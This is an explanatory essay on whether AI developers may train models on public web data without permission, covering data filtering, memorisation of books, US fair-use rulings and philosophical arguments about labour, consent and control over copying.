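# Training AI on public web data without permission: consent, ownership, fair use and the market power of AI developers

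## How public web data becomes a model, and who has a stake in it

AI developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, build their models largely from public web material that other people wrote, drew or recorded. They copy it in bulk, mostly without asking. People disagree, on both legal and ethical grounds, about whether developers should have to ask or pay. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), reported dozens of pending lawsuits in the United States alone.

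Suppose a stranger on a public forum asks why an amplifier hums. Someone who repairs old radios as a hobby writes three paragraphs in reply, explaining that the usual cause is a dried-out capacitor and how to find and replace it safely. Some months later a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, saves the page. An AI developer filters the page into a dataset and trains a model on it, without anyone asking the hobbyist's permission. Eventually someone else with a humming amplifier asks a chatbot, for which they pay a monthly fee, and learns about capacitors without visiting the forum.

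The hobbyist is a hypothetical example, but web data commonly takes this path. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, said in an October 2026 statement that its users' answers help train and improve AI models (reprinted by Slashdot in *Stack Overflow*, 2026).

### From a web page to a model

Most developers do not need to crawl the whole web themselves, because Common Crawl, a foundation that has copied web pages for more than 17 years, gives away an archive of over 250 billion pages. The archive remains a standard source. For example, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose web data came from Common Crawl pages up to October 2025.

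Raw crawls are mostly junk and repetition, so developers filter them next. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its methods in unusual detail, filtered 252.6 billion crawled documents. The institute removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. It then scored each page for quality with a small classifier. The classifier's training examples of good writing included ELI5, a collection of Reddit threads in which people explain things to strangers in plain words, so the filter is designed to keep text much like the radio hobbyist's answer.

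The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web pages, about one in eighty of the initial documents. An answer of 300 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) would make up roughly one part in twenty billion of the mix. Any one contribution is therefore negligible, but together the web pages supplied 76% of the training text.

Developers also clean the pages they keep, removing navigation buttons and counts of "likes". The Copyright Office notes that this sometimes removes the author's name or copyright notice too.

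A neural network works on numbers, so software splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. For example, if "capacitor" follows "the hum usually comes from a dried-out", the program adjusts the weights to make "capacitor" more likely there. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ in the data, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Developers repeat this across trillions of tokens, then train further on smaller, more carefully chosen sets so that the model follows instructions.

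A paid chatbot can also get the hobbyist's answer through a web search. Many systems search the web when a user asks a question, retrieve the text of the top results and have the model write its reply from them. This copying happens when the user asks the question, whether or not the page was in the training data, so a conclusion about training does not automatically apply to it.

### What the finished model holds

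Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described a model's weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. News publishers answered that models sometimes reproduce articles word for word. Both sides are partly right, because a statistical pattern can be as general as English grammar or as specific as a paragraph from a particular book.

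Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how often models memorise passages from books. They used 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, gave each model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability p that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Because p is the product of the probabilities of those 50 tokens, even a model that was 90% sure of every token would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, a level that a model almost never reaches on text it has not stored.

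Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and the researchers got a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel by typing in its first few words. The method feeds the model real text from the book, so it measures what the weights contain, not how often an ordinary user would see a copied page.

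Other work suggests that the amount memorised varies a good deal between models. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that larger models memorise more, and that rates vary widely between model families, reaching nearly 10% in the highest. OpenAI has called memorisation rare and "a bug, not a feature". Even if it is unintended, it is sometimes predictable. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) showed that before a later, smaller round of training starts, researchers can usually predict with good accuracy which passages a model will memorise. Predicting this for the main round has proved much harder.

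A model is more likely to memorize text that appears many times in its training data. It may therefore have memorized sentences by a famous novelist, but the radio hobbyist's writing has probably contributed only to its ability to describe, in general terms, how amplifiers fail.

### Copyright and fair use

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy, adapt and distribute it. The right arises as soon as the author writes the work down, so the hobbyist has it without registering anything. Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words and their arrangement, but not ideas or facts, so anyone may explain in their own words that old capacitors make amplifiers hum. Training is hard to place under this distinction because a developer may want only the facts and patterns but has to copy the full expression to get them.

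US law also excuses some copying under the doctrine of fair use, for which courts weigh four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use covers whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, which Mishcon de Reya, in *US Copyright Office report part 3 generative AI training*, explains as adding something new with a further purpose or different character.
- The nature of the work matters because courts excuse the copying of factual writing more readily than the copying of fiction or art.
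- The amount used is how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was to the whole.
- Market harm is the effect of the copying on the market for the work or on its value.

### Four complaints under one word

People call training "unauthorised" when they mean at least four different things.

"Without permission" may mean that the developer had no licence from the copyright owner. According to Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, the Office's position is that assembling a dataset and copying works for training generally infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence or a defence. Fair use is such a defence, so unlicensed use can still be lawful. Researchers sometimes cite the crawler's terms as their licence. *CORTEX* (2026), for instance, cites the terms of Common Crawl, which allow use for any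 purpose, including commercial use. But Common Crawl did not write the pages and cannot license their authors' work.

They may mean that the developer ignored a site's machine-readable request for named crawlers to stay away, usually made in a file called robots.txt. The site's owner writes that file, so it may not reflect what the hobbyist wants. Olmo 3 reports that its developers' own crawler for academic papers obeyed these files and did not bypass paywalls.

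People who say a model was trained without permission may mean that the developer broke a site's terms of service, the contract it offers visitors and members. These terms can forbid scraping even text that nobody holds a copyright in. They can also purport to give members' consent to AI training, but Loakman and Lin (2026) observe in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that ordinary users are not fully aware of what they agreed to.

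The complaint may also be that the developer used pirated copies. Books3, the source of Cooper and colleagues' 200 books, holds 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. It went into the Pile, a popular training dataset, alongside openly licensed text from Wikipedia. When a developer describes its data as "publicly available", it may only mean that the material was somewhere on the internet. In *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”*, Butterick reports finding several scrapeable copies of Butterick's own book through the pirate index Anna's Archive. Piracy is to some degree a separate issue in fair use, because the Copyright Office counts lawful access to the work as part of the first factor, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

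An argument can rebut one of these complaints without rebutting the others. The claim that posting in public amounts to consent has some force against the hobbyist, but it doesn't apply to a novelist whose book a stranger uploaded. A finding of fair use settles the complaint about licences but doesn't establish that the developer followed a site's terms. A forum may also allow all crawlers even though its members object.

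### Who has a stake

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of the firms and people involved in supplying AI, limits the term "stakeholder" to those with something at risk. Six groups fit that definition when AI is trained on public web data.

- Creators, from novelists to the authors of forum comments, can lose readers, sales and licence fees, and some care more about credit or control than about money. Butterick points out that a writer who depends on human visitors loses business to a model that conveys the same information, even if no sentence matches. Creators can gain as well, since many of them use the models.
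- People described in the data may have written none of it. They gain little from their own details being there and lose privacy if a model repeats them. The Olmo 3 researchers removed 4.9% of the academic-style PDFs that remained at one stage because of personal information, asking of each type of document whether anyone had intended it for the public. A conference paper passes that test and a bank statement fails.
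- Platforms, the companies that host what users post, can sell access to the posts but may lose the visits that produce new ones. By the count in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), Stack Overflow received 109,120 new questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026. The monthly number had already fallen by almost half from its 2014 peak, so chatbots do not explain the whole decline.
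- AI developers gain the raw material for a valuable product at little more than the cost of copying and processing it. They stand to lose licence fees, time and parts of their data if they must ask. Cooper and colleagues add that a court could in principle order the destruction of a model that contains infringing copies.
- Rival developers, including universities and small firms, gain from an open web on the same terms as the leaders. A duty to pay could help or hurt them, depending on the price and on who can afford it.
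- People who use the models gain quick and cheap answers. They lose if the communities behind those answers dry up. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

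People's stake in AI training seems to affect what they think is fair, though perhaps less than one might expect. Loakman and Lin asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be free to train on copyrighted material without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Even among practitioners, who would bear the inconvenience of asking for consent, 64% were against and 31% in favour. The respondents came from mailing lists, Reddit and similar channels, so the percentages are a weak guide to wider opinion.

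### Whose losses count

Some people argue that AI developers' interests deserve little attention because of the developers' market power. Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. Monopoly is the extreme case, in which customers have no real alternative. A very large firm can have little market power if its customers can easily leave.

If a developer does have market power, one could give its interests full weight, discount them or set them aside. For example, a rule requiring developers to license forum posts might, on some common scale, mean a loss of 10 for a developer and a gain of 8 for creators. At full weight, the rule fails, and it would pass only if creators gained more than 10. At half weight, the developer's loss counts as 5 and the rule passes. If the developer's interest is set aside, the loss counts for nothing, and the rule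 would pass even if creators gained only 1. Setting the interest aside removes the need to find out how large the loss is, which is a reason to ask for a good justification. Any losses the developer passes on to its users, through higher prices or worse models, would still need to be considered.

The argument from monopoly is that a developer's monopoly position justifies giving its interests no weight. It could be used to justify disregarding a developer's losses when we decide what it may take from the public, or letting others take from the developer, for example by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Disregarding a developer's losses would remove one objection to restricting developers, but would not by itself give anyone a right to what developers have made.

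People disagree about whether developers may train AI on public web data without permission. Some think learning from public work needs no permission, whether a person or a machine does the learning. Others think training without consent wrongs the people who made the work, even when they lose no money. As a compromise, some would let developers use the work without individual consent if they pay for it. Others think that when the developer is a monopolist, its interests may be disregarded entirely.

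## The view that learning from public work needs no permission

The radio hobbyist learned to repair amplifiers partly by reading service manuals, magazine articles and earlier posts on the same forum. Hardly anyone would say the hobbyist needed the writers' permission. Some people think a developer that trains a model on the hobbyist's answer is doing much the same thing and doesn't need permission either.

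The comparison has persuaded at least one American judge. In June 2025 William Alsup ruled on a suit by three authors against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) quotes him as saying that the models trained on books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", to create something different. Mike Masnick agreed with this part of the ruling in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup*, because people also learn from past works without replacing them.

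### Shoemaker's argument about artists

The philosopher Shoemaker (2024) gives the most careful version of the comparison in *Is AI Art Theft?*, which considers whether the law should let artists forbid image generators from training on their work. Shoemaker imagines a digital artist who lives on commissions and finds that fans can get similar pictures from Midjourney in seconds. The artist loses income, sees others profit from a style that took years to develop, and no longer controls what pictures in that style depict. Shoemaker accepts that these complaints may be legitimate but denies that they justify a right to forbid training.

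1. A finished image generator contains no copies of its training pictures and doesn't look them up. Shoemaker compares it to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre records the heights, materials, curves and motifs of the sculptures, and how these go together. A sculptor could learn a lot from the notebook, but no page of it is a copy of a sculpture.
2. What the generator takes from earlier artists is therefore what human artists take from one another, mainly styles and motifs.
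3. It harms those artists in the way a human competitor does, by winning customers with skills learned partly from their work.
4. A right that forbade training because of this use or this harm would also forbid ordinary artistic learning.
5. That would be bad for art. Artists would need licences from everyone who influenced them, much as inventors need licences for the patents they build on. Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would pay the dominant sellers far more than they collected.
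6. So the law should not create such a right.

Shoemaker also considers Kant's theory of copyright, in which a book is the author's speech and an unauthorised publisher makes the author speak against their will. Shoemaker concludes that training an AI on a picture doesn't force the artist to speak, because it doesn't show the picture to an audience.

An obvious reply to step 4 is to create a right that restricts only AI. Shoemaker considers this ad hoc, because if using someone's art as raw material were wrong, it would be wrong for people too. The only other reason for such a right would be to protect artists' jobs, and copyright never protected weavers from power looms. Shoemaker adds that people who want cheap pictures would gain from AI, probably by more than artists would lose.

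Shoemaker's argument seems right as a reply to the claim that merely using a work as raw material is wrong. But special rules for machines aren't always arbitrary. For decades, websites have used robots.txt files to set rules for crawlers that don't apply to human readers. Whether a rule for AI alone would be ad hoc depends on whether machine learning differs from human learning in some way that matters, and the argument can't settle that by itself.

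### Copying to reach ideas and facts

Lemley and Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from the rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas or facts. A person can use a book's facts without copying any of its text, but a machine has to copy the whole page to reach them. A copyright owner who can forbid that copying therefore in effect controls the facts too, a power the law never gave them. Lemley and Casey propose that copying a work to use its unprotected parts should be presumed to have a fair purpose, even when the whole work is copied.

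One of their examples is a self-driving car, which needs photographs of stop signs and has no use for the photographer's choices about light and composition. They also rely on an older case, *Sega v. Accolade*, in which Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own video games run on Sega's console. The court held that this was fair use because Accolade could not reach the functional parts of the software without copying the rest.

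Lemley and Casey wrote before ChatGPT, and most of their examples are systems that recognise things. They treat systems that generate songs or pictures as the hard cases, though they think training these might still be fair because the learning can be separated from the output. But they say fair use is unlikely to protect a system designed to write new pop songs in the style of Taylor Swift if its songs come too close to the originals. Most of the current dispute is about systems that generate text and pictures, so the article supports today's developers less firmly than its general principle suggests.

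The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) extended this kind of reasoning to chatbots in a filing of 1 September in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The department claimed that an OpenAI model uses articles to learn statistical patterns, including "vocabulary, syntax, and knowledge" (quoted in Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). Sag, a copyright scholar who has defended a similar principle of "non-expressive use" for well over a decade, broadly agrees with the filing. The department cited the president's policy of enhancing American dominance in AI as a reason for its interest in the case, and Sag notes that the judge may ignore the filing.

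The Allen Institute's filter for Olmo 3 favours pages that resemble good explanations, which suggests that developers care about how a page explains things as well as the facts it contains. This doesn't refute the argument, since copyright covers the hobbyist's particular sentences and nobody owns clarity or a patient tone. But it does mean that developers want something between bare facts and protected expression, and the two are often hard to separate.

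The first US appeals court to rule on AI training was less receptive. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described how ROSS, a start-up, built a search engine for legal research. A contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment. The engine created no text and showed users only passages from judgments, which anyone is free to copy. The court still held on 29 September that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw.

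Under the reasoning of *Fair Learning*, ROSS had a good case in one respect, because its product never showed anyone a headnote. Lemley and Casey make an exception for uses that directly interfere with the owner's core market, so they might accept the ruling against ROSS. But the ruling suggests that keeping copied expression out of the finished product is not enough to win in court.

### What copyright is for

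Another argument starts from the purpose of copyright. The US Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to authors "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Gwern, in *Copyright & AI*, infers that copyright should extend only as far as that aim requires. On this view, copyright needs a justification because it limits what everyone else may do with their own computers and printing presses, and an author's wish for control or income isn't one. AI developers should therefore need permission only if requiring it would advance knowledge and the arts more than letting them build models without it.

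Gwern argues that the prospect of training can't have discouraged anyone from writing or drawing before about 2022, because hardly anyone expected generative models to become good so soon. People posted their work, so they must have had enough reason to. Once released, the models proved useful in science and programming. In the future, an artist who loses a sale to someone with a similar but better picture will have a reason to improve, which Gwern regards as competition working properly.

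Gwern is more worried about newspapers. A model that can only draw on old articles can't replace today's news, but one that retrieves and summarises the current edition can, which might cut off the revenue that pays for reporting. Books seem safer to Gwern because any book that a summary can replace probably didn't contribute much, and the rest will keep their readers. An AI that can extract everything useful from a book can also usually find the same material in the book's sources, so authors can move on to work that machines can't yet do.

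The point about the past is correct, but the same reasoning would excuse cancelling the copyright in any novel the day after publication, because the novelist has already written it. Authors respond to what they expect will happen to their next book, and they now know about AI training. The argument about books is also weaker for original observations, because something like the hobbyist's discovery that a particular amplifier wears out its capacitors may have no earlier source that an AI could learn from.

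There is some evidence that the worry about newspapers applies to training as well as retrieval. Chatbots may have contributed to Stack Overflow's decline, because they can answer many programming questions from what they learned in training. But a duty to ask permission might not have helped much, because programmers would probably still have preferred the chatbot even if all of Stack Overflow's members had agreed to training and received a fee.

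Gwern's principle supports whichever rule produces the most progress. That might be a rule that makes developers pay, so the principle doesn't by itself imply that training needs no permission. It will also do little to persuade people who think authors have moral claims that don't depend on incentives. Gwern acknowledges that other countries' copyright systems include such claims.

### The "freedom to learn"

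The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a political version of the view in February 2026. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) argues that the web grew up on the understanding that people who can lawfully reach a page may "read it, analyze it, and build on it". Publishers could decide what to put online and what to keep behind a paywall, but they couldn't control what readers did with the information afterwards. Perault thinks people should keep this freedom when they use a machine to read.

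Perault relies mainly on precedents. Search engines copied the web without negotiating with every site, which would have been impossible. A publisher can't enforce a notice forbidding readers to summarise a book. In the early twentieth century the Supreme Court refused to enforce a notice prohibiting the resale of a book for less than a dollar. Perault concludes from these cases that governments should affirm fair use for training and reserve licensing for material that isn't publicly accessible and for uses that copyright does restrict, such as showing users a large part of an article.

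Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including start-ups that would have to pay for data under a stricter rule. Perault says the proposal should work for start-ups and argues that permission rules would favour large firms. The firm's interest is a reason to check which precedents Perault chose, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Search engines are a favourable example because they sent visitors back to the sites they copied, so most publishers welcomed them. Perault says AI crawlers "may also" bring traffic, and admits that some publishers already report losses.

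### How far a model resembles a human learner

Training can be defended without comparing it to human learning. Lee (2025), in testimony to a US Senate committee, defended training as highly transformative and quoted Judge Vince Chhabria's remark that a model's consumption of a book "is different than a person's". That difference can help the developer in a fair-use case, because courts look for a purpose unlike the original's. Shoemaker's moral argument that training is just more learning depends on the two being alike in the ways that matter. If they aren't, that argument would be seriously weakened, but a lawyer could still defend training as fair use.

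The most obvious difference is scale. Someone who read a page a minute without sleeping would need about 6,000 years to get through the 3.15 billion web pages in Olmo 3's final mix. A finished model can also write for millions of people at once. When the authors suing Anthropic warned of a flood of competing books, Alsup compared their complaint to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, from a group that represents copyright owners, called the analogy absurd, citing the speed and scale of generative AI and its ability to memorise. Chhabria also rejected the analogy, in a case against Meta, two days after Alsup's ruling.

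Shoemaker replies that more competition is still competition. One can add that scale makes each creator's contribution smaller. But Shoemaker concedes that human artists who borrow from others add work that those others can borrow in turn, and that each artist can take on only so many commissions. Shoemaker compares AI images to an invasive plant that grows in the same soil as native plants but may leave them no room.

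Rules can reasonably depend on quantity. A town might let anyone fish from the pier but require a licence for trawlers. That licence would protect the fish stock for everybody, though, without giving any individual a veto. The objection from scale therefore seems to support a collective remedy, such as a tax or levy, more strongly than a duty to ask each creator. Shoemaker's own proposal is a large increase in public funding for the arts.

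Another difference is that developers make full copies of works to train a model, while the visitor to the Louvre only took notes. Lemley and Casey acknowledge that these intermediate copies can infringe copyright even if nobody outside the company sees them. They reply that copying is how a machine reads, and point out that a person who reads an e-book also makes copies in the computer's memory. They want the law to let both people and machines learn "in the way they naturally learn".

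I find no good moral objection to a copy that serves only as a step towards learning and that nobody reads.

The harder problem is that some of the copies survive. Cooper and colleagues found two novels almost whole in Llama 3.1 70B. A notebook detailed enough to rebuild a statue would be a copy of the statue, so the first step of Shoemaker's argument fails for those books in that model, though it may well hold for the hobbyist's post.

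An AI model also differs from a human learner because it is a product. A company owns it, can copy it at will and charges for its use. People value human learning largely for the sake of the person who learns, and nobody owns that person. Chhabria objected to the schoolchildren analogy partly for this reason, saying that teaching a child to write is very different from building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works.

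Defenders have two replies. Perault treats the machine as a tool and says the freedom to learn belongs to the people who learn with it. Lemley and Casey say it doesn't matter who the learner is, because the value comes from parts of the work that belong to the public. They would give people the same protection, including scientists who photocopy journal articles to get at the data. Their position partly answers the University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?*, which argues that if the developers' reasoning excuses machines, it excuses people even more, because people memorise less and can't write hundreds of novels a minute.

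Perault's reply does not show that developers should be free to train without asking or paying. If the developer had paid for the hobbyist's answer, people could still be just as free to learn from it through a chatbot, as library users are free to read books the library bought. Perault would also have to show that requiring permission or payment would prevent useful models from being built or make them much worse. Sag and other defenders do argue that nobody could license the trillions of tokens a leading model needs, but that is a claim about cost, and the comparison with human learning does not support it.

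### Refusals, contracts and pirated copies

The view applies most directly to the complaint that developers trained without licences, because a licence is unnecessary if learning needs no permission.

Perault argues that sites should have standard, machine-readable ways to state their preferences about AI, but that compliance should stay voluntary, so a developer could lawfully ignore them. Perault would also give individual users control over their data and stop platforms from opting out on their behalf. A site could enforce some limits on access through its terms of service, but it shouldn't be able to use them to forbid what fair use allows. A court reasoned similarly when X, the social network, tried to use its terms against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data.

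Defenders of this view differ on pirated copies. Shoemaker assumes that developers collect pictures from places where any ordinary user may lawfully view them, so the argument doesn't cover a novel from a pirate site. Perault requires lawful access and would forbid developers to get around paywalls, but counts works "found publicly available online" as lawfully accessible. That wording leaves unclear whether developers may use a pirated book that a crawler finds on an open page, as could have happened with Butterick's.

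Alsup accepted the comparison with human readers but didn't think it excused piracy. His order, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes at length, describes pirating books that were otherwise available as "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer uses the copies for training and immediately discards them. Alsup didn't need to decide the case on that ground, because Anthropic had kept its pirated books as a permanent library, including ones it had decided never to train on again. Lee agreed with Alsup about training but disagreed about the pirated books.

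## The view that training without consent wrongs the people who made the work

Many creators object to training even when they can't point to a lost sale. Thousands of artists and the organisations that represent them have publicly condemned it, according to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026). *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 people working in visual art, writing and programming, describes a common complaint that developers used the work without asking, crediting or paying anyone.

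Even if training leaves the radio hobbyist no worse off, the developer might still wrong them by taking the product of their labour, by copying their answer in a way they are entitled to forbid, or by taking unfair advantage of them. Each claim needs its own argument, and any one could be right even if the other two are wrong.

### Labour and ownership

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. In his view, someone who works on something nobody owns, such as wild land, mixes their labour with it and makes it theirs, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others.

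*AI Art is Theft* (Goetze 2024) uses this account to defend artists who call image generators theft. Goetze says that training can't be theft in the way that robbing a museum is, because every artist still has the original. It isn't mainly plagiarism either, because generators rarely reproduce a training picture and users don't have to imitate a particular artist's style, though many do.

That leaves theft of labour. Goetze takes the idea from a digital artist's tweet, which compared developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. The bread may be good, but nobody asked or paid the farmer. Marx also accused capitalists of taking workers' labour, but Marx's workers sell their labour to an employer who owns the tools. Artists own their tools and never sold the developer anything. The argument runs roughly as follows:

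1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that are free for anyone to use owns what they make.
3. Creative work uses materials of this kind, such as language, ideas, stories, techniques and works whose copyright has expired.
4. So artists own the works they make.
5. Building a model from those works without permission is like baking a cake with stolen grain. The baker has put in some work too, but had no right to the grain.
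6. So developers have no right to use the works to build models.

This is a moral argument, and Goetze doesn't claim that current law supports it. In 1991, the US Supreme Court rejected hard work as a basis for copyright. Adam Moore, a professor at the University of Washington, defends moral rights in intellectual property in a new book. But he accepts that a system that picks up a writer's "look and feel" breaks no copyright law, according to *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (Schwartz, 2026).

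The argument covers hobbyists as well as professionals. Some philosophers think Locke meant to reward people for the unpleasantness of work, so someone who writes about amplifiers for fun would have only a weak claim to own that writing. Goetze replies that the claim comes from owning oneself, and that people who enjoy physical work also own what they make.

The obvious problem with the comparison is that the farmer loses the grain, whereas the hobbyist's answer is still on the forum after a crawler copies it, and the hobbyist can still reuse or sell it. Goetze accepts this and gives up the idea that theft requires a loss. On the revised account, theft means using something without the consent of the person who has a claim to it, and it is wrong because it disrespects that person.

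Using someone's property without permission can plausibly wrong them even if it does no damage. Someone who takes a neighbour's rowing boat out at night and returns it undamaged has wronged the neighbour, even if the neighbour never finds out. But owners don't control every use of their things. A passer-by is free to sketch the boat, or to learn from it how to build one. Locke's account of property explains why the boat belongs to the neighbour, but not whether training is more like rowing the boat or sketching it.

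Step 3 also weakens the conclusion. If nobody owns language, ideas and techniques, then nobody owns most of what a model learns from the hobbyist's answer. The hobbyist learned the same kinds of things from service manuals and owes their authors nothing. The labour argument is stronger when the model memorizes the work itself, as Llama 3.1 70B did with the first Harry Potter novel.

Goetze replies that people share their work on certain terms. Artists post pictures knowing that other artists will learn from them, and they generally think this is good. They had no such understanding with developers, and until recently most didn't know that anyone was collecting their pictures for training. Goetze compares them to Facebook users who shared personal details to keep in touch with friends, and then had those details used by the company to target advertisements. On this view, anyone who wants to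 use what people have shared in a way they haven't accepted has to ask them first.

This explains why a developer might need permission when an art student doesn't. But the argument now barely depends on labour, because Facebook's users have the same complaint as the artists, even about data such as their birthdays, which they did no work to create. The reply also depends on what people happen to accept. Search engines began copying pages before there was any accepted practice, and few people now think this wronged anyone, so the lack of an accepted practice can't be enough to make a new use wrong. There would also have to be some sign that people reject the use, and Loakman and Lin's survey is some evidence that they do.

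The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* extends Locke's argument to a model's output. Creators and developers both put labour into that output, so both should own part of it. One might object that teachers would then own part of their students' essays. The reply is that a model's output depends wholly on its input, while human learners add something of their own. That isn't quite right, because the user's request and some random choice also shape what a model writes. And if shares were proportional to the length of each contribution, the hobbyist's share would be tiny, and it would be odd for someone who owned so little to have a veto over everyone else's shares.

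### Control over copying

Creators might instead have a right to decide how others copy their work. James McIntyre defends such a right in *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). Bozenhard summarises and criticises the paper in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026).

McIntyre views learning as extracting patterns from information, which both people and machines do, and doubts that any difference in how they do it matters morally. A right that restricts only machines would therefore need some other basis. McIntyre considers one argument from patents and another from galleries.

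A patent is stronger than a copyright. Copyright in a description of a pump lets the author stop people from copying the description, while a patent on the pump lets the inventor stop people from building one. If creators had a right as strong as a patent over their works, they could forbid a developer to train on those works, even if the finished model kept no copy. It seems they could also forbid an art student to learn from them, but McIntyre argues that the student's right to freedom of thought usually outweighs the creator's right. A model has no moral status and therefore no right to freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the creator's right when a machine does the learning.

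The patent argument cleverly answers Shoemaker, who held that any right against training would also forbid ordinary artistic learning. The creator's right can be the same against AI training and human learning, because the student's own right protects the student. But McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have rights this strong, because of the nature of authorship.

There are other reasons to doubt it. The hobbyist also publishes answers using what they read in service manuals, and might charge for repairs. Freedom of thought doesn't obviously protect either activity, and if the people who wrote the manuals held something like patents, they could perhaps forbid both. The people who use a model also have freedom of thought, so a ban on training might restrict theirs even if the model has no claim of its own, though probably not by much, since they could still read the forum.

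McIntyre prefers the argument from galleries, which doesn't need such a strong right. A gallery may let visitors look at its paintings but forbid photography. Similarly, a website's owner may let people read its pages in a browser and forbid crawlers that collect pages for training. A browser also makes a copy, but the owner may allow one copying technology and refuse another.

The gallery can forbid photographs of a painting that has been out of copyright for centuries, without showing that a photograph would harm anyone or infringe copyright. This helps against the legal scholar Bracha's argument that copying a work strictly for training doesn't infringe copyright at all. Bracha reasons that nobody will ever read the copy for its expression, so for the purposes of copyright it is an "irrelevant physical fact". That may be correct about copyright, but the gallery's rule still applies to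 a visitor who promises never to look at the photographs.

However, the gallery's right comes from its control of the room, so it doesn't seem to cover a painting that has left. A developer that gets the hobbyist's answer from Common Crawl's archive may never have visited the forum. The argument offers even less protection to a novelist whose book a stranger has uploaded to a pirate site, because the pirate controls that site. A gallery that puts up no sign has also arguably not forbidden anything. The argument therefore seems to support an opt-out rule, under which developers may use whatever a site's owner hasn't refused them, rather than a duty to ask first.

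Bozenhard's main objection is that McIntyre set out to show that creators may restrict the copying of their work, but the gallery argument gives this power to whoever owns the site. McIntyre replies that creators sometimes have a good deal of leverage over owners and can negotiate for protection. Bozenhard thinks this is true only of a few famous artists. The rest depend on galleries for an audience, recognition and the prices they can charge, and on large platforms in much the same way. Meta trains its own models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have had no practical way to refuse. An artist who objects can leave Instagram, but then loses the audience there.

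The objection seems right to me for most creators. If the hobbyist's forum invited developers in, the gallery argument would give the hobbyist no complaint against them. The argument shows only that a developer who ignores a site owner's refusal wrongs that owner. When the owner is also the creator, as with an illustrator's own portfolio site, this is enough to show that the developer wrongs the creator.

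### Who answers for the borrowing

Bozenhard would base restrictions on "inspirational responsibility", which means that people can answer for how they use other people's work. We can praise James Joyce for what *Ulysses* does with Homer, and blame a plagiarist for taking credit for someone else's work. We might even ask someone to explain why they are reading a book full of misogynistic jokes. It makes no sense to ask a model to explain itself, because it has no intentions. Bozenhard argues that creative communities need this kind of responsibility, because without it people would care less about credit and originality and trust one another less. That would be a reason to restrict training without restricting human learning.

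But a developer's staff choose the training data, and they can give reasons for their choices, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Bozenhard considers this reply in the case of objectionable training data, and answers that so many people may then be responsible that there is too much responsibility. This doesn't seem like a serious difficulty, since we hold a film studio responsible for using a song without permission even though hundreds of people make the film.

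Developers can't answer for everything a generator produces, though. When a picture looks like a particular artist's work, perhaps nobody at the company chose the resemblance or knows about it. Sometimes the user chose it. Goetze describes how people got better fantasy scenes from the image generator Stable Diffusion by adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to their requests. Its developer, Stability AI, disabled this for Rutkowski's work only after he objected in public. If neither the developer nor the user chose a resemblance, nobody may be able to explain it.

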